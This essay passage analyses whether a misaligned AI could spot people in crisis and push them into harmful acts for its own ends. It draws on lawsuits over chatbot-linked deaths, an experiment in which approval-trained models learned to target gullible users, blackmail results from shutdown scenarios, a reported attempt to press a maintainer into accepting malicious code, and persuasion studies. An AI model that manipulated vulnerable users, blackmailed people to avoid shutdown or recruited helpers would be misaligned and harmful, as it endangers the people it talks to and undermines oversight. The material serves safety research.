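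The early weakness may come partly from how the test was graded. The judge received a description of the whole scenario, including its expected ending, but not the earlier conversation. A friendly answer to a child who has a secret best friend looks much worse to a judge that has been told a breakdown is coming. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, since it wrote the users' lines and a smaller related model graded the answers. And because those lines were fixed beforehand, no model could get more information from a user by asking a question, as a real chatbot can.

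The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones do better. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information on how real people talk to their chatbots about mental health. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o and two other models of its generation.

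The remaining failures tend to occur when a user presents the matter as a task. Recent models still helped with stories about suicide when details suggested that the stories were about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, attributes this to poor detection, saying that models "aren't great" at it and go on to help with the task. Her explanation is plausible, but a transcript cannot rule out that a model noticed the distress and completed the task anyway. A model that did so would have the ability that premise 2 requires.

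### Signs that build up over weeks

A crisis may also not show in any single message. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that the risk usually lies in how a long exchange develops, as the user becomes more certain, sleeps badly and loses contact with other people. Someone can deteriorate without the chatbot writing anything that a safety test would mark as unsafe. Most tests run for about five turns or fewer, while the harmful episodes that clinicians see can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. The article offers an argument with examples and no new measurements, though it draws on an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in one.

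If Morrin is right, a copy of the AI that sees only one conversation will often miss a crisis that would be obvious from a month of them. Remembering one user would therefore be far more useful to an AI trying to exploit people than a brief look at millions. That memory would also help the AI time a final push. But more text doesn't always lead to better judgement. In OpenAI's own test of 40-turn conversations, which Morrin cites, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October 2025 version was steadier.

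In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50 per cent in tests about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in tests about harm to others. When the signs were spread over separate chats and the model could use the safety summaries, the gains were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. The company did not publish the starting levels, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 safe replies in a hundred to 60, or from 60 to 90. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they are mostly reliable but contain some errors. All of these results come from OpenAI's own tests, on cases it chose for their difficulty.

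The nonprofit Common Sense Media got a poorer result from a related system, the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which can alert parents to signs of acute distress. It set up more than a dozen test accounts, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The alerts came late or not at all, and only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the feature was active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. So few accounts cannot establish a failure rate, and a late alert may reflect a cautious threshold or a queue for human review rather than a failure to recognise distress.

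### Distressed, open to influence, or dangerous

All these tests concern whether a user is distressed. An AI looking for helpers would also have to judge whether it could influence that user, and whether the user would go through with a harmful act. People easily confuse these three judgements because all three conditions are present in the best-known cases. The spy cases show that they don't always occur together, since John Walker's daughter was in distress but would not be recruited, and Gregg Bergersen was easy to deceive although he was in no evident crisis.

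There is much less evidence about who is open to influence than about who is distressed. OpenAI's closest category is emotional reliance, which covers users who show signs of attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Such users may well be more likely to take the model's advice, but OpenAI did not measure whether they do what ChatGPT suggests. In interviews by Vecchione and colleagues, participants described growing dependent on a chatbot that repeatedly validated their view of events, yet many were aware of the risks, and some set limits or stopped using it. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which a model learned to target the 2 per cent of simulated users who were open to manipulation, though simulated users may reveal this more readily than real ones.

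A model may not be able to judge a user's openness to influence from a transcript, because that openness depends on what the user is asked to do as well as on who they are. A lonely user might accept a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with his sister but refuse to damage his employer's equipment. Morrin wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue. Those questions come close to measuring openness to influence, and Morrin proposes them because the text alone does not supply the answers.

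Predicting harm is harder still. Morrin notes that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the link between a disturbed mental state and real-world harm is not straightforward. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others who seem to have lost touch with reality pose no danger to anyone. A model that relies only on what people volunteer is poorly placed to identify high-risk people who say little.

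OpenAI's software flags possible threats, but trained staff assess them, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the person intends. Staff use flexible criteria for calling the police, since a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI gives no figure for how many of the people it flags would have gone on to hurt someone. It could hardly know, because it bans some of them and reports others, which may change what they do.

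Shaw and Sellers had similar doubts about how well their critical-path model predicts betrayal. Users may tell a chatbot things their employer never hears, but it cannot see them arrive late, argue in the corridor or ignore security rules. Better information would not remove the problem of false alarms, which outnumber true ones when the outcome is rare. The published tests are also a poor fit here because they cover suicide, self-harm and violence, which are unlike a night worker leaving a row of old machines running. OpenAI says it may later extend its work on context to areas such as cyber safety.

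### Detection meant to protect users

Developers are trying to make models better at recognising people in crisis in order to help them, and the same ability would let a misaligned AI find such people. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, and the company now instructs the model to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Developers cannot sensibly respond by making models worse at this, because a chatbot has to recognise that someone is desperate before it can suggest a helpline or a call to a friend. Over a million people a week appear to raise suicidal plans with ChatGPT, and some of them, like Rottenberg, have told nobody else.

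The two uses differ in how much error they can tolerate. Offering a helpline to someone who turns out to be fine causes only a moment's irritation, so a protective system can flag people even when the signs are weak. OpenAI accepts that the alerts its staff send after reviewing possible self-harm cases may not reflect exactly what the person is going through. If an AI seeking helpers mistook an angry but loyal employee for a potential saboteur, he could report its suggestion to his manager. Such an AI would need to judge individuals correctly far more often than a safety system does, and the published tests do not show that any model can.

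## Exploiting a crisis by accident, through training or by intent

An AI that can recognise a crisis also needs a reason to exploit it, and the first premise is that it has one, an aim of its own that people could help it achieve. A chatbot seriously harming a distressed user doesn't prove that such an aim exists, because the same harm can happen in three ways. It can happen by accident, when a chatbot that tends to agree and play along does so with a person who is losing touch with reality. It can happen through training, if the developer's methods rewarded the model for taking advantage of people. Or it can happen by intent, if the AI picks the person and the moment because it expects the result to serve its goal.

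Accident, training and intent would lead to different behavior if exploiting a crisis stopped benefiting the AI. A chatbot that harms people by accident would carry on, because the benefit never influenced it. A model with a trained habit would also carry on until further training removed the habit. An AI acting with intent would leave the person alone and try something else. Nobody can run this test on a conversation that is already over, so the evidence has to come from court filings, surveys of real conversations and experiments.

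### Jonathan Gavalas and the "AI wife"

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, worked in his father's debt relief business. He started using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself on 2 October. His father sued Google in March 2026, and Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. Unless another source is named, the details that follow are allegations by the family's lawyers.

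Gavalas's crisis was an ordinary one. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that Gavalas was going through a divorce and went to Gemini "for some comfort and to talk about video games". A Wall Street Journal report on the chat logs, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, adds that early on he wrote about problems with his wife and Gemini replied sympathetically. He also used Gemini for practical tasks such as writing, shopping and planning trips.

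The tone changed after he activated a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and began talking to it by voice. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* reports that, according to the lawyers, the exchanges resembled a romance within days. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports their claim that Gemini took on a persona he had "never requested or initiated", which called him its husband and its king. He came to believe that this "AI wife" was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. By late September he was following its instructions on missions to free it.

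On 29 September Gavalas went to a storage area near the airport, wearing tactical gear and carrying knives. He had instructions to intercept a truck transporting a humanoid robot and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle, the digital records and any witnesses. No truck came. Another mission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user’s delusions and death*, made Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the target of a "psychological strike". After several missions failed, Gemini encouraged Gavalas to kill himself and presented his death as a way to join the persona. He died on 2 October.

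Google answered in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. It also conceded that its models are not perfect. Google's press statement linked to an evaluation of self-harm scenarios in which, Fortune (2026) reports, only Gemini 3 passed every critical test. That result is encouraging for current users, but it doesn't apply to Gavalas's case, because he used an earlier model.

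The logs seem to support part of each side's account. Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* says the Journal's reporters found in the transcripts that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was an AI engaged in role play and gave him a hotline, then resumed the scenario. The lawyers say that when he asked outright whether this was role play, Gemini denied it. Both could be true, since the logs fill about 2,000 printed pages. The two sides will also argue over how Google monitored him. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the family alleges that 38 automatic flags on his account led to no intervention.

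MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) summarises Google's argument that the family's claims are really about what the chatbot wrote, and that courts have refused to apply the law on defective products to ideas because of the free speech problems. If the judge agrees, the case could end without a trial or any finding on what Gemini did.

This closely resembles, in form, the scenario that the argument predicts. Gemini asked a man whose marriage was failing to rescue it, and he went out armed to help. But the aim he served was fictional, because Gemini runs in Google's data centres and nothing Gavalas did to a truck in Miami could have freed it. An AI trying to escape would have sought someone like Marek, the invented night worker, who could reach the relevant machines. The reminders that this was role play are also hard to reconcile with a plot, because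 an AI trying to use Gavalas would have had good reason to keep him from doubting the story. A simpler explanation is that the model continued a science fiction romance as it would have continued any other story, and Gavalas had stopped treating it as fiction.

That explanation isn't proven. A misaligned but incompetent AI might also set its helpers absurd tasks, and one man's transcripts could not rule that out. The evidence of an aim would be stronger if separate copies of Gemini had steered different people towards acts that would serve the same practical goal. Nothing in the reports on Gavalas suggests that this happened.

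His family's lawyers don't allege that Gemini had a goal either. They argue that its behaviour "was not a malfunction", because Google designed it to stay in character and to keep people engaged by making them emotionally dependent. If they are right, Gemini's behaviour served Google's commercial aim.

### Jaswant Singh Chail's companion

By contrast, Jaswant Singh Chail came up with the plan to kill the Queen himself, and the chatbot's replies only expressed approval. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his Replika companion, which he had named Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* (2023). He was psychotic at the time of the offence, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

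If his family's account is accurate, Gavalas got both the persona and the missions from the chatbot. A system with no goals could then invent a violent plan as well as endorse one. This would support the argument's later steps, because it would mean that an AI's suggestions can lead a man to set out with knives. It would not support the first premise.

### How agreement feeds on itself

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for such cases that doesn't require the chatbot to have an aim. The title is a play on the old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. The proposed cause is a feedback loop between chatbots, which tend to agree with users and adapt to them, and people whose illness or isolation makes it harder to check a belief against reality.

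The loop can start with a small worry. A man who lives alone tells the chatbot that his neighbours seem to be watching him. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, replies that his concern is understandable and asks what else he has noticed. He takes this as support and comes back the next day with a longer list and more certainty. Because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier sympathy, its next reply starts from the assumption that something is going on. Meanwhile he talks less to his sister, who would have told him that the neighbours were only waiting for a parcel.

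This account explains how a series of replies that each look harmless can end badly, which is also Morrin's argument about long conversations. Many studies have found that chatbots flatter people, and psychiatrists know that isolation strengthens delusions, but the loop as a whole is still mostly a proposal. Someone who is becoming psychotic may well spend more time with a chatbot *because* he is becoming psychotic, in which case the transcript records an illness that the chatbot did not cause. Friends, sleep, boredom and other influences must also usually stop the loop, since very large numbers of people chat with flattering software without losing touch with reality.

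The loop explanation also doesn't fit the Gavalas case well. A loop amplifies what the user brings to it, which in his case appears to have been a divorce and an interest in video games. Either he supplied more of the fantasy than his family's lawyers say, or the model contributed material of its own.

### How often it happens

Court cases cannot show how common any of this is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring that in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used software to rate and summarise the conversations instead of reading them. The software looked for three kinds of risk: that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs about reality, lead them to hand their moral judgements to the AI, or lead them to hand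 over decisions and actions that ought to rest on their own values.

Severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common of these at the severe level, and it occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Anthropic's own summary of the research gives the rate as about one in 1,300, and puts severe risk of distorted actions at about one in 6,000. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In the sample of 1.5 million, that works out as:

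| What the software rated as severe | Rate | Conversations in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the user | about 1 in 300 | about 5,000 |
| Risk of distorted beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1,150 |
| Risk of distorted actions | about 1 in 6,000 | about 250 |

At these rates, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would produce almost 17,000 with a severe risk of distorted actions. But most of what the researchers mean by a distorted action is far less serious than a crime. In a typical cluster, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, received scripts that specified how many hours to wait before sending them, and came back for the next instruction. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Others acted in the real world on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, which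 is more troubling, but the researchers do not present this as common.

The figures measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also count conversations, not people, and the software rated each one separately. Someone who slid into a delusion over forty evenings might have produced forty conversations that each looked only slightly odd, so the study is weakest at detecting the slow deterioration involved in the feedback loop. The figures come from a single company's assistant, and an app that sells companionship might have much higher rates.

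With few exceptions, the more severe the signs of vulnerability, the more often the software found a risk of distortion and evidence that distortion had occurred. One would expect this pattern if chatbots amplify their users' troubles, but also if people in trouble bring up more subjects in which distortion is possible, such as a hated ex-husband.

### What training on user approval can teach

Such accidents become more serious if the developer's training rewards them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a company trains a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from its users. Companies have reason to do this because users' ratings are free and satisfied users come back.

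The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to a large number of simulated users, and another model, playing the user, rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated version. Nobody instructed the model to manipulate anyone. Its replies varied at random, and training kept the variations that the simulated users liked.

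The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In one, the user talked to a chatbot therapist about a problem such as drinking, theft or violence. In another, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. In the third, the user asked for advice on whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, the user asked questions about politics.

At first every simulated user had a weakness that led them to reward harmful replies. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew. The therapist encouraged users who already wanted to drink, steal or become violent to do so. The booking assistant falsely told users that their tickets were booked, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users were unsure about a risky act, such as gambling for the first time or neglecting their medication, the adviser learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many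 more users went ahead.

The most relevant result came from a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, in which the researchers made only 2 per cent of the users "gameable", meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. The other 98 per cent preferred good advice. Treating everyone the same way would have lost the approval of one group, so the highest score went to a model that could tell the two apart. Training produced a model that behaved properly with nearly everyone and harmfully with the 2 per cent. The effect showed little sign of fading when the researchers made the gameable group even smaller.

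The cues came from a short profile attached to each user, much like the notes that a chatbot with memory keeps. It listed details such as age, job, relationship status, history and character traits. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the profiles. The researchers instructed it to suggest that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, and that the others made their own decisions. When the researchers gave the trained model two users who differed only in their traits, it encouraged the harmful behaviour in the gullible one but not in the other.

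The therapy conversations illustrate the earlier distinction between being distressed and being open to influence. Every user in them had a problem, so the model could not have chosen its targets by distress. It learned to identify which troubled users it could influence. A misaligned AI looking for helpers would need the same skill, and this small model acquired it just by being trained to win users' approval.

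Two obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of it in some runs, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

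Standard tests also missed the problem. On public tests of flattery and toxic language, the model that targeted the 2 per cent scored the same as it had before training, unsurprisingly, since those tests contain no gullible users with profiles. Adding safety examples improved the scores of models that remained harmful with the targeted users. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to test the model with the kind of user it had learned to exploit.

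The researchers also let a model trained on a population with 10 per cent gameable users write out its reasoning before it replied, in notes the user could not see. In these notes, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find excuses for what they already want to do. They do not treat it as proof of a plan, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. The harmful advice looks more like a trained habit with a justification attached than the pursuit of an aim.

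### Limits and follow-ups

The users were all simulated, because Williams and colleagues thought a trial with real people too costly and possibly unethical. Claude wrote the personas, which may reveal their weaknesses more plainly than real people do. The researchers report that the effect persists when the profile does not describe the user as gullible, which partly answers this objection, but those users were simulated too. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs of up to ten, the training became unstable and did not increase the harm much, so the experiment does not show what would happen over the weeks of confiding that the argument involves.

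The Llama model is also old and small. The same harms appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times its size, with 27 billion parameters, but today's leading systems are much more capable. A more capable model might follow its safety training more reliably, or it might be better at identifying users who are easy to influence.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well on standard tests before release, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The episode supports the idea that training on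 user feedback can make a model flatter real users, but it doesn't show that a model can learn which users to target. The public noticed this flattery, but a model that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in use for months.

Sharma and colleagues add evidence from a different company. Among conversations that Claude users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also examined a preference model, a program that scores replies during training in place of a human judge. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Training on real users' ratings would therefore push a model in the direction that Williams and colleagues simulated, although how far depends on what else the developer rewards. The researchers also suggest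 an innocent explanation, that people may simply want to defer to somebody.

The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model, because the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed.

### From winning approval to using people

Ordinary training on approval can teach a model to exploit a crisis for a thumbs-up, but it has no direct way to teach a model to recruit someone like Marek. In the experiment, the reward was a rating that arrived almost at once in the same conversation, and training could reinforce the behaviour thousands of times. Marek's decision to leave a row of machines running would have produced no rating, and no developer's training data contains thousands of night workers whose favours to the AI counted towards its score.

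A defender of the argument can fill the gap in two ways. The first is generalisation, in which a model that has learned to get ratings from gullible people goes on to get other things from them. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits carried over between topics within one kind of conversation, and often between quite different kinds. This is modest support, because in every case the model was still seeking approval. Nobody has shown such a habit leading a model to seek servers or allies.

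The other way is to change what the training rewards. Developers increasingly train AI agents on long tasks, and some of these depend on another person's agreement, as in sales, fundraising or negotiation. If desperate people agree more readily, training that rewards agreement would favour agents that find desperate people, just as thumbs-up training favoured targeting the gullible 2 per cent. Such an agent would be much closer to recruiting helpers, because it would have learned that distress makes people useful. The advice conversations are slight evidence for this, since the model was rewarded for what users did after talking to it. But Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic, because they had decided in advance that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly.

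To learn to exploit particular people through training on approval, a model also needs personal information about them. A model trained on paid raters' approval usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on the average one. If it learns from its users and remembers them, it can learn what works on each type of person. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping users' ratings out of training, or at least by keeping personal details away from any system that learns from those ratings, though the second option would lose some of the personalisation that users like.

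### Blackmail and false identities

The best-known evidence that an AI might deliberately exploit a person's private life comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email account. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent.

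The blackmail comes closer to intent than anything in the Gavalas logs or the thumbs-up experiment. The models often wrote beforehand that the affair gave them leverage. The blackmail also practically disappeared when the researchers removed both the plan to replace the model and the conflict between its goal and the company's. If the models had merely been continuing a lurid story, whether the threat would gain them anything should have mattered less.

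Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had closed off gentler options, which left the model with little choice but blackmail or failure, and they had made the affair easy to find in a small inbox. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic knew of no such case outside the laboratory. It has since reported that its newer models hardly ever use blackmail in this test. Those models also remark more often that a scenario looks like a test, and this one has been well known since 2025, so they may blackmail less partly because they recognise it.

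If the fictional executive had given in and cancelled the shutdown, he would have been a witting helper. But the AI's threat to expose his secret would have created a crisis rather than exploited an existing one. This is closer to what Wilder calls ripening, in which a recruiter adds to a target's troubles, than to a last word of encouragement to a man who is already wavering. Blackmail is also weaker than encouragement in one way, because the victim knows he is under attack and may choose to confess to his wife rather than obey the AI.

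During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 used false identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. If he had accepted it without knowing its purpose, he would have been an unwitting helper. The incident is therefore the best available evidence that a model will, without being asked, try to recruit someone to further a goal of its own, even if that goal was only to pass a test.

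The model appears to have picked the maintainer because he controlled the code, not because he was in distress. An AI that needs something specific, such as a server, a password or a signature, would naturally start with that need and look for whoever controls it. The argument about personal crises mostly goes the other way, from a distressed user to how that user might be useful. An AI could combine the two by checking whether any of the users who confide in it control what it needs. Neither the blackmail experiments nor the maintainer incident required that step, because each model already had a target.

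Researchers could test the missing step directly by giving an agent a task that it can finish only if one of several simulated people helps. Some of these people would be recently bereaved or badly in debt, and the agent would choose whom to talk to. The researchers would measure whether it approaches the distressed people more often than chance, in one run where distress makes people more likely to agree and in another where it doesn't. An agent that favored distressed people only when distress made them easier to persuade would be exploiting their crises on purpose, while one that approached them equally often in both runs would more likely be following a habit.

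## Whether a well-timed push moves people to harmful acts

In the invented story of Marek, the night worker, the AI's encouragement made the difference. This is very hard to establish with real people, as three more invented cases illustrate.

Ilse, Tomas and Ruth each look after their employer's backup files, and each has a grievance against the company. Ilse decided last week to delete the files and is waiting for a quiet night. Tomas has twice come close to deleting them but lost his nerve. Ruth complains as bitterly as the other two but would never destroy her colleagues' work. One evening a chatbot encourages all three to go ahead. By morning Ilse and Tomas have deleted the files and Ruth has not.

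Only Tomas acted because of the push. Ilse would have acted without it, and it failed to move Ruth. But Ilse's and Tomas's conversations might look almost identical, since both wrote that they were tempted, received encouragement and acted within hours. A transcript doesn't record what either would have done without the encouragement.

Researchers get round this by comparing groups. Suppose they could find 200 people with the same grievance and the same access, and randomly choose 100 to receive the encouragement. If 30 of those 100 deleted the files and only 20 of the others did, the encouragement would account for about ten deletions, although nobody could say which ten. This is a net figure. The result would be the same if the encouragement led 14 people like Tomas to delete the files and made four people like Ilse suspicious enough to stop.

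The answer also depends on the time frame. If Tomas would have deleted the files a month later anyway, the chatbot only brought the deletion forward. That would still be enough for an AI that needed the files gone before an audit on Friday.

### Petitions, donations and opinions

Researchers cannot ethically encourage people to commit crimes, so they measure small, lawful acts instead. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, two experiments in which 14,779 British adults each talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. Some talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The others chatted about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email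 address.

A short persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The people it moved resemble Tomas, at least when it comes to petitions. An exploratory analysis supports the comparison, since the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Among those who did not, the conversation was better at changing opinions than at getting signatures.

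Changing people's minds and getting them to act seem to be different skills. The versions of the AI that shifted opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. Most earlier research on AI persuasion measured only opinions, so it provides little evidence about premise 4. The effect on action may also weaken when the act takes more effort. Participants could click up to a hundred times to raise extra money for the petition's sponsor, and those who had talked to the persuasive model clicked only 2.3 more times on average. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one petition, on child poverty.

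In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, argued by text for positions on British policy that they had chosen and researched in advance. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, so its advantage probably comes from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large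 Language Models* had found too little evidence to say that AI and human persuaders differed overall.

In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking for about ten minutes with a professional canvasser or an AI. The researchers hired the 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

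When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on what they gave. The AI's effect on opinions in the earlier experiments also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. This fading would be a problem for anyone who wanted lasting converts, but not for a final push, since the act has to happen only once. It might even make timing more important, if encouragement that Tomas receives on Monday has worn off by the next time he is alone with the backups. A follow-up after several months cannot show how much wears off in a few days.

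It is also unclear how an AI's persuasiveness changes when someone talks to it every night. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the AI became less persuasive over the course of the experiment while the human persuaders held steady, perhaps because participants got used to the AI's style. But the participants were answering a series of questions, not confiding in a companion they trusted.

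### Hidden goals and agreeable advice

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, came closer to the scenario by giving an AI a goal that it hid from the person it was talking to. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model's goal might be to steer someone towards a riskier investment fund, a particular food supplement or one side of a policy debate. Some participants talked to a version told to use manipulative tactics, and others to one given only the goal and told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

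In the policy conversations, the version instructed to manipulate did so in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other version. Even so, the two were about equally effective in most comparisons. Both did better than the cards at getting people to sign a petition and to stake a small bonus on an investment plan, but neither got people to act in the health conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in participants' beliefs and behaviour. This is only a correlation, and the model may have used such appeals when it was already failing to persuade. Still, it counts against the assumption that emotional pressure is what would make an AI's push effective.

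An AI that only gives advice may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average pledge was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

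The model in this experiment had instructions to advise and not to persuade, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how it would divide the money, it gave everything to charity 20 times out of 20, but in conversation it suggested giving £36.70 on average. The comparison with the Save the Children experiment is loose because the sums, charities and models differ, but an AI seems to change what people do when it is trying to, and not when it is only being agreeable. Premise 4 would then depend partly on premise 1, because flattery without an aim would have much less effect on what people do. Agreement alone could still have swayed a few undecided people without noticeably changing the average across several hundred.

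*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which participants reported following a model's advice on more personal matters (health, careers and relationships) after 20-minute conversations. It also cites evidence that people were less willing to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants judged how immoral an act was and how much punishment it deserved, discussed it with a chatbot, judged it again, and received a follow-up two weeks later. This study comes closest to testing wrongdoing, but judging a theft less harshly is very different from stealing.

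### From a £1 donation to a crime

People who donate part of a £1 bonus are giving away money they received from the researchers minutes earlier, to a cause most people admire. Tomas would have to break the law, hurt colleagues he knows, risk his job and keep it all secret afterwards. Both of Hackenburg's teams acknowledge that the acts they measured required little sacrifice, and Akbulut and colleagues excluded real harm from their study on ethical grounds.

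The effect in percentage points would almost certainly be much smaller for a crime, because far fewer people are close to committing one. Suppose a conversation doubles the odds that somebody acts. If 20 per cent of people would have signed a petition anyway, the share rises to 33 per cent, a gain of 13 points, which is about the size of the smaller petition effect. If one person in 10,000 would have sabotaged their employer anyway, the share rises to two in 10,000. Among a million such people, the push would produce a hundred extra saboteurs.

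The doubling in this calculation comes from an act that people approve of, and nothing shows that it carries over to one they would be ashamed of. A chatbot that recommends a petition sounds public-spirited, but one that recommends sabotage sounds broken or sinister, and the suggestion might make Tomas reconsider. The experiments show that AI can get wavering people to act, but not that it can get them to do serious harm, and a larger version of the same experiment wouldn't settle this.

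### Distress and timing

None of the experiments on petitions, donations, hidden goals or lottery money selected people in crisis, or compared the same push at a good and a bad moment. Some of the thousands of participants must have been going through a divorce or a bereavement, but the published results do not report them separately. Akbulut and colleagues list the exploitation of vulnerable people, and conversations about mental health, companionship and romance, among subjects for future work. If crises produce the tunnel vision that Wilder describes, distressed people might be easier to influence than these participants, but they might also be too preoccupied to take up a stranger's project.

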